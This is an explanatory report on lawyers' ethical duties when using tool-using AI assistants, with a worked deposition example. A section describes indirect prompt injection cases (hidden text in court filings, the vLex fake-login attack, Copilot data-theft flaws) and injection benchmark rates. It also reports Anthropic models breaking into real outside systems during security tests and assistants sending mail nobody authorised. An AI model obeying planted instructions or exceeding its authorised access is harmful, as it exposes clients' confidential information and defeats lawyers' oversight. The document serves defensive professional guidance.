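# Lawyers' duties of competence, confidentiality and supervision when using AI assistants that call other software

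## The assistants lawyers use and the rules that bind them

In the United States, the courts of each state adopt and enforce rules of professional conduct for lawyers. These rules require lawyers to do competent work, keep clients' information confidential and supervise the people who help them. The drafters had human helpers in mind, such as junior lawyers, secretaries, investigators and copying services. Lawyers now also give work to AI systems, some of which open a mailbox, search a firm's files or send a document during a task. Bar bodies and courts have mostly applied the existing rules to this software.

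### From chatbots to agents

All of these products run on a language model, a program that generates text in response to text. A plain chatbot does only that. If a lawyer pastes in a clause from a lease and asks for simpler wording, it returns a paragraph. It does nothing more until she types again, and it has no access to her other files.

A tool-using assistant can operate other software during a task. The model generates requests, known as tool calls, and a surrounding program carries them out, for example by running a search or opening a file. The program feeds each result back to the model, which then generates either another request or a final answer. LawNext, a news site on legal technology, published an early example in 2025. Its writer asked Deep Research, a research agent that OpenAI had just released, for a report on every bar ethics opinion about generative AI. The assistant first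 returned questions about scope, such as whether to include informal guidance. It then went through web pages and produced a long report. The whole process took 15 minutes. The writer was impressed but said he had not verified that the list was complete.

That assistant read only public web pages. A connector is a standing link to a system such as email, a calendar or a document store. It lets the same kind of software read client files or write to them.

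Bar authorities use the term agentic AI for assistants that carry out several steps with little or no prompting. In the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bar's ethics committee describes systems that can pursue a goal, select tools and execute tasks without a person stepping in. Its examples include revising a pleading over several rounds, preparing discovery responses (the answers one side owes the other in the exchange of evidence before trial) and handling client intake. When someone writes to a firm's website about a dispute with a landlord, for example, an intake system might ask follow-up questions, open a file and book an appointment before any lawyer has seen the person's name.

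The categories overlap, and a product can move from one to another when someone turns on a connector or a scheduled task. The State Bar of California therefore ties the care a lawyer must take to the system's level of access and autonomy. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, one assistant might have access to a firm's whole document store but wait for approval before every step, while another might run unattended every night but read only public court dockets.

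Lawyers' use of AI has grown faster than firms' management of it. In a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals reported in *AI Adoption Is Outpacing How Firms Manage It* (Heidrick, 2026), 69 percent used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31 percent in 2025. Among firms with more than 20 lawyers, 58 percent had adopted AI. However, 54 percent of firms had no structured training, and only 9 percent had a written policy that they actively enforced. The barriers firms cited most often were data security (46 percent), ethical issues (42 percent) and lack of trust in the results (39 percent).

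These numbers need some caution because Heidrick works for the company behind the survey, 8am, which sells software to law firms, and the piece ran as sponsored content on the D.C. Bar's website. The headline figure also combines all general-purpose tools, so it doesn't show how many lawyers use an assistant that can open a mailbox or send a document.

### Who makes the rules, and what follows from breaking them

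No national body licenses lawyers in the United States. According to the preamble to the Model Rules, printed in the American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*, ultimate authority over the profession rests largely with the courts, which in practice means each state's highest court. The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary organisation, the country's largest for lawyers (LegalTechTalk, 2024, relaying a Reuters story). Its Model Rules bind nobody until a state adopts them, and states make changes when they do. California also keeps its duty of confidentiality in a statute. State and city bar bodies differ in their powers. California's state bar administers licensing and discipline under the state Supreme Court, while the New York City Bar Association is a voluntary body whose ethics committee can only advise.

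Each rule has a numbered text, which lawyers call the black letter, that sets out the obligations, followed by comments that explain the rule. A lawyer can be disciplined for breaching a provision that uses "shall", but has a choice under one that uses "may". The comments often use "should", but under the Model Rules they "do not add obligations to the Rules", and only the text is authoritative.

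States give the comments different standing. The Kansas Supreme Court adopts the rules and comments together as rules of the court in its *Kansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). In the order at the front of the *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* (2005), the Minnesota Supreme Court prescribed the rules but included the comments only for convenience, and in August 2022 it repeated that it had neither approved nor adopted them. This difference has some bearing on AI because the Model Rule on competence mentions technology only in a comment. It is easy to overstate, though, because most comments are worded as advice, whether or not a court has adopted them.

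An ethics opinion is a bar committee's reading of the rules for a type of situation, and it ranks below the rules it interprets. Muchman (2024), a law professor on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, writes that these opinions are meant to guide courts, lawyers and the public. A judge may find the reasoning persuasive but is free to reject it. The committee states in the first footnote of *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) that the laws, court rules, conduct rules and opinions of each jurisdiction control.

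If a lawyer files a brief drafted by an AI assistant and it cites a case that does not exist, the lawyer can face consequences from the court, the state's disciplinary authority and the client. The judge can impose a sanction, which is a penalty within the case, such as fining the lawyer or striking the brief. The power to do so usually comes from the court's procedural rules or its inherent authority over proceedings. Separately, the disciplinary authority can act against the lawyer's licence, with penalties from a reprimand to disbarment. The client may also have a malpractice claim, a civil suit for money in which the client must show that the lawyer fell below the standard of care and so caused a loss.

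The American Bar Association's Model Rules are meant to keep discipline and malpractice separate. Breaking a rule does not in itself give anyone a right to sue or create a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty, but it may be evidence of a breach. The conduct rules alone therefore do not establish Muchman's claim that uncritical reliance on AI output is "almost certainly malpractice", which is a prediction about how courts will see the standard of care.

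Disciplinary authorities are supposed to judge a lawyer's conduct on the facts as they stood at the time, and to weigh how wilful and how serious it was. Because the software changes every few months, a check that was reasonable for a 2024 chatbot may be inadequate for a 2026 agent. A flaw that nobody could have known about should not count against the lawyer.

### The text of the rules

Rule 1.1, on competence, requires lawyers to represent clients with the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the representation". Under Comment 8, lawyers should keep up with changes in the law and legal practice, including "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology".

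Under Rule 1.4, on communication, a lawyer must reasonably consult the client about the means of reaching the client's objectives, keep the client reasonably informed about the matter and respond promptly to reasonable requests for information. Paragraph (b) adds a duty to explain things well enough for the client to make informed decisions. Using an AI assistant is a choice of means, so the rule can apply to it even where no confidential information is at risk.

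Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, protects all "information relating to the representation of a client", whatever its source. That is much wider than attorney-client privilege, the evidence rule that shields confidential lawyer-client communications from compelled disclosure. Under paragraph (a) the lawyer may not reveal such information without one of three grounds:

- the client's informed consent;
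- implied authorisation, where the disclosure helps carry out the representation;
- an exception listed in paragraph (b).

The listed exceptions to the duty of confidentiality include preventing death or serious injury, preventing or repairing certain frauds by the client, getting advice on the lawyer's own ethical position, defending against a claim, obeying a court order and checking for conflicts when a lawyer changes firms. None allows a lawyer to reveal information just to save time, so if passing client information to an outside AI provider counts as revealing it, the lawyer will ordinarily need the client's consent or implied authorisation.

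Paragraph (c) deals with leaks. The lawyer must make reasonable efforts to prevent inadvertent or unauthorised disclosure of client information and unauthorised access to it. The wording has travelled intact into state law in Minnesota, as the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules* shows. Comment 18 lists factors for deciding what is reasonable:

- how sensitive the information is;
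- how likely disclosure is without further safeguards;
- what those safeguards would cost;
- how hard they would be to put in place;
- how far they would hamper the lawyer's work, for instance by making an important piece of software too difficult to use.

The list is open-ended, and no factor has a fixed weight. Unannounced merger terms call for more protection than a brief already on the public docket. A lawyer who made reasonable efforts does not violate paragraph (c) merely because someone gained unauthorized access. Comment 19 applies similar reasoning to messages in transit. A lawyer needs no special security where the method of communication carries a reasonable expectation of privacy, though sensitive information may call for extra protection.

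Rule 5.1 covers supervision of other lawyers, Rule 5.3 covers supervision of nonlawyers, and both impose duties at two levels. Partners and others with comparable authority must make reasonable efforts to put in place firm-wide "measures giving reasonable assurance" of proper conduct. Under a comment to Rule 5.1, such measures include procedures for detecting conflicts of interest, tracking deadlines, accounting for client money and supervising inexperienced lawyers. A lawyer with direct supervisory authority over someone must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that person's conduct is proper. Measures other than a written policy could satisfy the managers' duty, but if Heidrick's 9 percent is anywhere near right, many firms probably have no written policy for AI.

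Paragraph (c) of the American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* (2022) also makes a lawyer personally responsible, in two situations, for a nonlawyer's conduct that would break the rules if a lawyer engaged in it. The first is when the lawyer ordered the conduct, or knew of it specifically and ratified it. The second is when a managing or supervising lawyer learned of it while there was still time to avoid or limit the harm and failed to take reasonable steps. A partner who knew nothing of a clerk's indiscretion is therefore not responsible for it under paragraph (c), but may still have broken paragraph (a) if the firm had no measures in place to prevent it.

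The comments to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015), which closely tracks the ABA's version, explain what supervision involves. Under Comment 2, lawyers should instruct assistants about confidentiality in particular, and allow for their having no legal training and facing no professional discipline. Comment 3 extends the duty to outside services, such as a document management company or an internet service that stores client information. How much the lawyer must do depends on the provider's experience and reputation, the nature of the service, the contract terms protecting client information and the law of the place where the work happens. The rule refers throughout to a "person", and bar bodies have taken different approaches to whether that can include software.

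### Outside help before generative AI

The American Bar Association's committee had been applying these rules to outside services for about fifteen years before it turned to generative AI. Its 2008 opinion on outsourcing covered services such as a local photocopy shop, a vendor running a firm's computer system, and foreign lawyers drafting patent applications. Lawyers could use any of these services but remained responsible for the result. The committee told them to consider checking the provider's references, investigating the security of its premises and network, and perhaps even asking how it disposed of its rubbish. It strongly advised written confidentiality agreements and said lawyers should verify that the provider was not working for the client's opponent on the same or a related matter.

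The opinion was strict about consent. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before sending protected information to outside entities over which the firm "lacks effective supervision and control", the committee wrote, because implied authorisation does not cover them. Twenty years earlier, in an opinion on temporary lawyers, the committee had reasoned that a client who hires a firm accepts that the firm's own personnel will see the file, and it had treated a closely supervised temp as one of them. In 2008 it declined to extend that reasoning to a typical outsourcing arrangement.

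In 2012 the ABA revised the Model Rules to address outsourcing and technology. According to the ABA Journal's *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*, the outsourcing revisions changed the commentary but not the black-letter rules. The drafters said they were neither endorsing nor rejecting outsourcing.

Later opinions put more weight on precautions. The committee addressed email and other electronic communication in Formal Opinion 477R (2017). The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 498* (2021), on lawyers who work away from an office, quotes that opinion at length. Under 477R, a lawyer may generally send client information over the internet after making reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access, judged case by case on the Comment 18 factors. Unencrypted email is not always secure enough. Firms must also set policies, train people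 periodically and check that the policies are working.

Opinion 498 comes closest to addressing the problems of AI assistants. The committee advised lawyers to read the terms of service of their hardware and software, and warned of "data-soaking" products whose terms might claim ownership of users' information or reserve a right to sell it. Lawyers who store files in the cloud should choose a reputable company and take reasonable steps to keep the information confidential and accessible. They should reassess their systems periodically as technology changes. When talking about client matters, they should switch off the listening function of smart speakers and virtual assistants unless the device is helping with the practice. If a breach happens, the lawyer has to tell the affected clients, a duty that the American Bar Association had drawn from Rule 1.4 in 2018.

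The 2008 and 2021 opinions are not fully consistent. Read literally, the 2008 outsourcing opinion would require informed consent before a firm stored any client file with a cloud company, since few firms have effective control over a large technology business. Opinion 498, from 2021, sets no such condition for cloud storage. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish companies that store files from outsourced lawyers or reviewers who read and work on them. An AI assistant has features of both, because its provider is a technology company selling a subscription, but the product processes the content of the file and may pass parts of it to further services.

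On July 29, 2024, the ABA's committee issued Formal Opinion 512, the first national ethics opinion on generative AI. It applied the existing Model Rules duty by duty and referred lawyers to earlier opinions on outsourcing and email for help with vendors. As Muchman recounts, the committee expected to have to update its guidance and defined generative AI as tools that create new content in response to a user's prompts, which fits a chatbot better than a system that acts unprompted.

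State bodies began to address agentic AI explicitly in 2025 and 2026. The State Bar of California's 2026 guidance replaced a version from November 2023, and the bar's committee took up agentic systems at the request of the state Supreme Court. The guidance covers any present or future computational system that generates "outputs, recommendations, or actions". Much of it uses "must" and "must not", but it is guidance on existing duties. Lawyers are bound by the California rules and statutes that the committee lists beside each passage.

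## Where client information goes when an assistant uses tools

A lawyer can't judge whether she has protected client information unless she knows who received it. Sending a file to a photocopy shop gives it to one company, but an assistant that uses tools can send parts of it to several within a few minutes, and the lawyer often sees only the finished answer.

### A deposition, step by step

Suppose Maya Ortiz, a lawyer at a mid-sized firm, represents a warehouse worker who broke his leg when a forklift tipped over and is suing the company that serviced it. On Thursday Ortiz will depose the company's maintenance manager, questioning him under oath before trial. She asks her AI assistant to prepare an outline of questions and to draft a message asking her expert witness, an engineer, to check the technical points. The assistant has connectors to the firm's email and document store. It can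 also search the web and query an outside legal research database.

| Step | What goes out | Who receives it | What may stay there | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ortiz gives the task | Her instruction, plus any notes the assistant saved from earlier sessions | The assistant's provider | Chat history and logs | A first tool call |
| 2. The assistant searches email | The names of the client, the manager and the expert | The firm's email company | A record of the search | Messages and attachments, including advice to the client |
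| 3. It searches the document store | Search terms, then requests for particular files | The company that hosts the firm's documents | An access log | Medical records, repair logs, Ortiz's notes on what the case is worth |
| 4. It searches the web | The manager's name, the forklift model, the suspected fault | A search company, then the operator of each page the assistant opens | Query and visit logs | Safety notices, news, the manager's professional profile |
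| 5. It queries the legal database | A legal question with some facts of the case | The database company, and perhaps an AI provider behind it | Search history under the firm's account | Court decisions, perhaps with a summary |
| 6. It drafts the message to the expert | The text of the message | The email company, and the expert if the message goes out | A draft, or a sent copy in two mailboxes | A confirmation |

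Whatever the tools return also goes to the assistant's provider, unless the firm runs the model on its own machines. A language model typically keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding program resends the accumulated text (the instruction, the emails, the medical records) for each new step. Ortiz typed only two sentences, but by step 6 the provider may have received material from every source in the table.

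The same design lets information move between steps. When the model writes the web query in step 4, its input text includes the medical records and the notes on settlement value. Unless someone has built a filter or an approval step, only the model's behaviour keeps those details out of the query.

Steps 2 and 3 can bring in a great deal of client information. Filevine, which sells case management software to law firms, advertises an assistant that can draw on all of a firm's data about a matter, including internal notes, emails, texts, medical and insurance data, settlement histories, conflict checks and archives on expert witnesses. The company argues, reasonably, that partial information produces misleading answers. An outline that leaves out the second repair log, for example, would serve Ortiz badly. But giving the assistant access to more of the client's information also means that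 a fault could expose more of it.

An assistant can also create new information as it works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes seven states of information in such systems: collected, retrieved, transformed, inferred, generated, remembered and acted upon. It argues that traditional data governance covers only collected information. In Ortiz's case, the assistant might infer from the medical records that her client's leg was already weak before the accident. That inference would be at least as sensitive as the records. No document in the firm contains it and no folder permission covers it, but it could now be stored in the provider's chat history.

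### Queries that describe the case

A search query can reveal a matter without naming the client. If the assistant searches for the manager's name, the forklift model and "mast chain failure" together, anyone who can read the query log learns that somebody suspects this manager's work on a particular part. That discloses the lawyer's theory of the case and, if the lawsuit hasn't been filed, that there may be a case at all. For an unannounced merger, a query containing the names of both companies might reveal the deal.

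Lawyers typed revealing queries into search engines long before AI assistants existed. With an assistant, the lawyer no longer writes the queries and may never see them, and a single task can involve dozens. A careful paralegal would search for the forklift and the manager separately. An assistant might do the same, but Ortiz cannot confirm it unless the product displays its tool calls.

When the assistant opens a web page, whoever runs the site also gets a record of the visit. If the assistant visits the service company's website forty times in the week before the deposition, the company could notice, though it probably couldn't tell who was behind the visits if they came from the provider's servers. Detailed questions are safer in the legal database in step 5 than on the open web, because the database's contract with lawyers can restrict what its operator does with their searches. The confidentiality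 rule and the client's consent determine how much client information a lawyer may disclose in either place.

### Access wider than the task

Ortiz's task concerns only one matter. However, a connector usually has the permissions of the person who set it up, and her login gives access to every matter she works on and probably many she has never heard of. Firms have tolerated such broad access for years because people rarely look through old folders, but an assistant can search them all at once.

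In *The hidden risks lurking beneath legal AI*, Perez describes a firm whose AI research tool indexed closed matters going back more than a decade. Nobody had chosen to include them, but the tool was designed to index everything it could open, and no one had reviewed the firm's years-old folder permissions. This is an anecdote about an unnamed firm, and Perez has a commercial interest because he runs an IT company that serves law firms, but the mechanism is ordinary enough to be believable. He adds that in many firms former employees technically still have access and interns can see old matters unrelated to their work.

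Wide access also lets information cross from one matter to another. Suppose another lawyer at the firm once advised the forklift service company, and the firm put up an ethical wall, a barrier that keeps that file from anyone working against the company. If the assistant searches with Ortiz's own permissions, and the document store enforces the wall, the assistant can't retrieve the old file. If the firm instead built one index of all its documents and gave the assistant a separate account that can read everything, the assistant may return passages from that file, and Ortiz might not realise where they came from.

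An ethical wall wouldn't help if the same lawyer had handled both matters. She may have settled an earlier claim against the same company on confidential terms. She is entitled to open that file, but not to disclose the earlier client's figures for the present client's benefit, and a search for the company's name would return both files. An assistant that saves notes between sessions could also mix information from the two matters weeks later, without any search.

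### The Copilot fault of January 2026

Firms can label sensitive material to keep it away from an assistant, but the labels work only if the software enforces them. In January 2026 a fault caused Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, to summarise emails that users had labelled confidential. The labels work with data loss prevention policies, which are settings meant to stop software from handling or passing on protected content.

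TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery of the fault to January 21. The fault affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes. Received messages could still be exposed, because a sent reply often quotes the whole thread beneath it. According to LawFuel's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Read Your Confidential Emails*, the fault lasted for weeks before Microsoft deployed a fix, and the company declined to disclose how many organisations were affected.

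Microsoft said in a statement to Windows Report (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*) that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". By this account, access controls stayed intact and Copilot returned to each user only emails that the same user had written, so the failure was much smaller than a leak to strangers. But the label was meant to keep the content out of the assistant altogether, and Microsoft accepted that the behaviour fell short of its intended design.

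If Ortiz had drafted a candid letter to her client about the weak points in his case and labelled it confidential, Copilot could have used the letter to answer another question. She might then have pasted that answer into a message to the expert. More careful labelling wouldn't have prevented this, because the error was in Microsoft's code. A firm that had set its labels correctly and had no sign that they were failing would have a good argument that it made reasonable efforts, but a weaker one if it had never tested whether the labels worked with the assistant. According to LawFuel, Microsoft had warned in its own documentation that labels behave inconsistently across its applications.

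### Copies held by other companies

Each company in the table may keep its own record, on its own terms. If Ortiz deletes the conversation, the provider may remove its copy, but this doesn't remove her searches from the search company's query log or the legal database's search history. The product she pays for may also run on another company's model, store its data with a third and send some requests to more specialised services.

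Even a careful reader of a product's terms can struggle to identify these companies. The State Bar of Nevada's *Vincent AI Review* gave Vincent AI, vLex's legal research assistant, 3 out of 5 for compliance. It found that vLex's policies generally met current standards but that sharing data with partners "introduces some uncertainty". A small firm with no technical staff is unlikely to find out more than the state bar did.

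Access granted to one company can expose files held by another. In *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025), the security researcher Schapiro describes a fault he found in Filevine's system in October 2025. It gave him full administrator access, with no login, to a law firm's files stored with Box, a separate company. By his count, more than 100,000 of the files were confidential. He reported the fault to Filevine at once and published his account in December with the company's permission.

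The Filevine case was an ordinary failure of access control in a product sold as legal AI. Such failures predate generative AI, and no model caused this one. Vetting Box wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the weak point was Filevine's access to the Box account. Every connector creates standing access of this kind, and a thief who obtains it doesn't need to deceive an assistant.

### Instructions hidden in documents

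A language model receives Ortiz's instruction, the emails and the web pages as one run of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from the material it is meant to work on. In a prompt injection, someone supplies text that the assistant treats as an instruction. Testers call the attack direct when the user types that text, and indirect when the assistant reads it in something else, such as a document or web page. Ortiz is not going to attack her own assistant, so her concern is indirect injection.

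Lawyers are more exposed to hidden instructions than most office workers because so much of what they read comes from opponents. In discovery, the forklift company might hand over ten thousand pages. If one page held a hidden instruction to leave out certain repair logs, the assistant's outline could omit the best questions and still look complete.

Litigants and lawyers have already hidden instructions to AI models in court filings. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) describes a self-represented man in Connecticut who filed a motion in July 2026 with invisible text instructing any AI model reviewing it to agree with him. The court did not use AI to review filings, but the judge noticed the text on a printout and sanctioned him. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers who had hidden an instruction to its AI system in a filing. The system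 had flagged the passage before the model processed it.

A weakness in Vincent AI was potentially more serious because it put the lawyer's own account at risk. The security company PromptArmor disclosed it in December 2025, a month after the practice-software company Clio bought vLex, Vincent's developer. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a test in which a user uploaded a document containing hidden text and asked Vincent an ordinary question about it. The answer included the hidden text, and the user's browser then displayed a fake vLex login page over the chat. Anyone who typed a password there would have given it to the attacker.

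PromptArmor also got code to run in the user's browser, and concluded that an attacker could probably have used this to take over a user's session and reach client data. It reported finding no way to take over vLex's servers or to pull data across from one customer to another. vLex fixed the problems before PromptArmor published, and PromptArmor praised its speed.

The Vincent weakness does not fit neatly into the usual description of prompt injection. The user asked for the quotations in the document, and the model returned them, including a false one. Much of the fault therefore lay in the web page, which ran any model output as if it were trusted code. A better model might have caught the false quotation, but stopping the page from running it was the more dependable fix.

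Microsoft's Copilot has also had weaknesses of this kind. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a flaw that combined prompt injection with older web security problems. An attacker could use crafted links to steal emails and authentication codes. The security company Varonis discovered the flaw, and Microsoft patched it. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that an earlier Copilot flaw, EchoLeak, allowed data theft without any action by the user.

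Nobody knows how common such weaknesses are in legal products. Artificial Lawyer's *PromptArmor To Protect Lawyers From GenAI Vendor Security Risks* (2025) said in April that the site knew of no public list of incidents involving well-known legal AI tools. The Vincent and Filevine disclosures came later that year. One reason there may be few others on record, according to Schapiro, is that companies often pay the person who finds a fault and have them sign a confidentiality agreement. The short public record is therefore weak evidence that the products are safe.

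Lee and Wood argue that the damage from an injection depends on whether anything screens the document before the model processes it, and on what the product can do with the model's output. They advise firms to check documents as they enter, since reviewing an answer "cannot tell you whether the model was following your instructions". That slightly overstates the limits of review, because Ortiz would have a fair chance of noticing that repair logs were missing from the outline if she compared it with the logs themselves. But reviewing the outline would not undo a tool call that had already sent her client's medical records to a stranger, and a good outline might show no sign that this had happened.

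### How often injected instructions work

Developers now publish figures on how well their models resist prompt injection, and the newest models do far better than those of a year ago. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 percent robust against direct injection and 97.13 percent robust against indirect injection. If those scores are the share of attacks that the model resisted, about 1 in 10,000 direct attacks succeeded, compared with nearly 3 in 100 indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 was also weaker against attacks that came through tools and outside content.

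Results for a single model can differ widely between tests. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has three quite different scores:

- In 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser, no attack succeeded. The Decoder takes the figure from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, and describes it as a result for Anthropic's own software.
- On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts. The figure for the previous model, Opus 4.8, was 5.5 percent.
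- On a test of office tasks by PromptArmor, attacks succeeded 10.0 percent of the time, give or take 4.2 points.

The office test resembles Ortiz's task most closely. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and inserted attacks based on ones the company's researchers had found in real products. One task was to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. Attackers might try to steal data, plant ransomware or change a system without permission. Fixed automated checks determined whether each attack had worked.

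Across the original 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was added later, had the lowest rate at 2.4 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 7.6 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0 percent. Grok 4.5 had the highest rate at 91.4 percent, though the rate for its successor, Grok 4.7, was 33.3 percent. The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the top few models means little, but the gap between the best and worst is far too large to be chance. The choice of model therefore matters, but many legal products don't make it obvious which model they use.

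PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and advertises its test as having the highest success rates on leading models. It therefore has a commercial interest in high numbers, while Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in low ones. The setting probably also explains much of the difference. An Anthropic browser product includes Anthropic's safeguards around the model, and a firm may not get those safeguards if it buys the same model inside another company's product.

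Repeated attempts raise the risk. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. GPT-6 Sol's indirect score implies a failure rate of 2.87 percent. At that rate, ten attempts would give an attacker about a 25 percent chance of succeeding at least once, slightly less than the 28.7 percent you would get by multiplying the rate by ten.

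Real attack attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, a model since superseded, operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, success would be almost certain by the 25th, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Some attacks apparently fail no matter how often they are repeated. The same model in a restricted coding environment resisted all 200 attempts, so the setting mattered more than the number of tries.

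These figures measure how often attacks succeed. Most documents contain no attack, so a 10 percent success rate doesn't mean that one task in ten goes wrong. How often opponents plant instructions in the documents they hand over is unknown. But even a 2 percent success rate is hard to accept for an assistant that reads an adversary's documents and can send email without asking. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. For now, restricting what the assistant can open and send protects firms more dependably than choosing a model that resists most attacks.

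### Actions nobody authorised

Ortiz asked for a draft. If her email connector can send messages as well as save them, whether the email is saved or sent depends on which tool call the model generates. An injected instruction could cause it to send, but so could an ordinary misreading. Suppose she had written "get this to the engineer before Thursday". Some people would take that as permission to send, and an assistant might too. It could also pick the wrong engineer from her contacts, perhaps the one working for the other side.

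A message sent too early may contain the notes on settlement value from step 3, and someone who receives it by mistake has no obligation to forget them. Sending the notes to the right recipient is also a problem, since opposing lawyers can sometimes obtain what an expert witness has received.

Permission to read a file does not determine what an assistant may do afterwards. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore divide its authority into four parts: the data it can access, the inferences it can draw, the tools it can use and the actions it can take. Ordinary access control covers only the data. The other three need what they call action control, which is applied just before the assistant acts. For Ortiz, this might mean a connector that can save drafts but not send them, or a prompt for her to approve each message.

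Instructing an assistant not to use a system is a weaker safeguard than denying it access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. *When AI agents go rogue and breach security* (Martin, 2026) compares such an agent to a new associate who has been told that every file is a training exercise and so treats a live file as one too. Martin, who runs a legal AI company, advises firms to use controls that software cannot reason its way around and to limit which systems each tool can reach.

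He also tells firms to decide in advance how long to keep records of what a tool did. Without a log of tool calls, Ortiz couldn't find out which queries went to the search company or whether the message to the engineer was sent, and she would struggle to tell her client what had been exposed. But a full log contains the emails and medical records that passed through each call, so the firm has to protect it like any other copy of the client's file.

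## Confidentiality: choosing a provider, getting consent and limiting access

Under Rule 1.6, a lawyer needs informed consent or implied authorisation to pass client information through an AI assistant, and must make reasonable efforts to prevent leaks. Before Maya Ortiz connects her assistant to the injured warehouse worker's file, she has to look into the assistant's provider, decide whether to ask for her client's consent, and choose how much the assistant can open and send.

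Perlman (2024), in *The Legal Ethics of Generative AI*, considers the confidentiality issues "not especially novel" because lawyers have used cloud services that raise similar ones for many years. The old concerns about passwords, deletion and ownership do still apply to storage. But the comparison is less apt for an assistant that writes its own search queries, because it can send information out unprompted, which a cloud folder doesn't do.

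### What to find out about a provider

In a 2024 ethics opinion, the D.C. Bar advised lawyers to start by asking whether a product saves what they enter and whether their use of it will affect the answers that people outside their firm get later. They need both answers because a provider might store conversations for a month without training on them. If either answer is yes, lawyers should be cautious and, depending on the circumstances, find a more trustworthy product, negotiate better terms or enter only information that isn't confidential.

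Training is the harder of the two to undo. When a provider trains a model on customers' conversations, the text slightly changes the numbers inside the model, and the model may later reproduce part of that text for a stranger. The chance that Ortiz's note on the value of the case would resurface word for word is probably tiny, but the provider couldn't remove the note from the model the way it could delete a file.

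The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) takes a longer checklist from the bar's earlier opinion on cloud computing. Under it, a lawyer should:

- make sure the provider has an enforceable duty to keep the information confidential and secure, and to tell her about a breach or a legal demand for client information;
- investigate the provider's reputation, security measures and policies, including any limits on its liability;
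- find out whether the provider keeps the information, both during the subscription and after it ends, or claims any ownership of it.

A slogan on a product's home page is unlikely to create an enforceable duty. Even a contract may give little protection if it caps the provider's liability at, say, a year's subscription fees and a leak exposes a client's medical history.

The State Bar of California states more bluntly in its 2026 guidance that reasonable efforts "require more than reliance on generalized marketing assurances". A provider could truthfully advertise that it never trains on customers' data and still store or transmit that data insecurely. The bar suggests reading the terms of use, privacy policy and technical documentation, and in some circumstances consulting a security expert. It also points out that a user may accept a product's terms by using it. A lawyer who tries a free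 tool on one client letter may therefore have agreed to terms she has never seen.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025), by the Washington State Bar Association's ethics committee, states that a vendor's promise of confidentiality is not enough by itself, because its terms must satisfy Rule 1.6. Suppose Ortiz's provider promises confidentiality but reserves a right to use "de-identified" customer content to improve its product. Even with her client's name removed, anyone in the local forklift trade could identify the case from the model of the truck, the broken chain and the date.

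The Washington committee suggests comparing the vendor's terms with industry practice, checking whether the vendor has kept its promises and finding out how it handles information. Lawyers should repeat the review periodically because terms and technology change.

Some documents carry restrictions that neither the provider nor the client can lift. The Washington committee warns in a footnote that court orders and discovery agreements may limit what a lawyer can share with an AI tool. If the judge has ordered that only the lawyers and their experts may see the forklift company's repair logs, Ortiz needs to check whether that order allows her to give them to an AI provider, even if her client consents.

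### When a court overrides the contract

A court order can prevent a provider from deleting data as it promised. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that users' deleted chats might contain evidence. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

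The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as access by software developers who had no special agreement. It did not cover Enterprise, Edu or customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which OpenAI keeps no inputs or outputs after responding. Team was a business plan for small groups, so a small law firm that had taken some care might well have chosen it. OpenAI published an explanation about three weeks after the order. A district judge upheld the order in June.

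OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and the company returned to its usual deletion schedule. However, it had to retain the logs it had already set aside and keep preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged. In January 2026, the district judge also upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over a de-identified sample of 20 million other stored chats.

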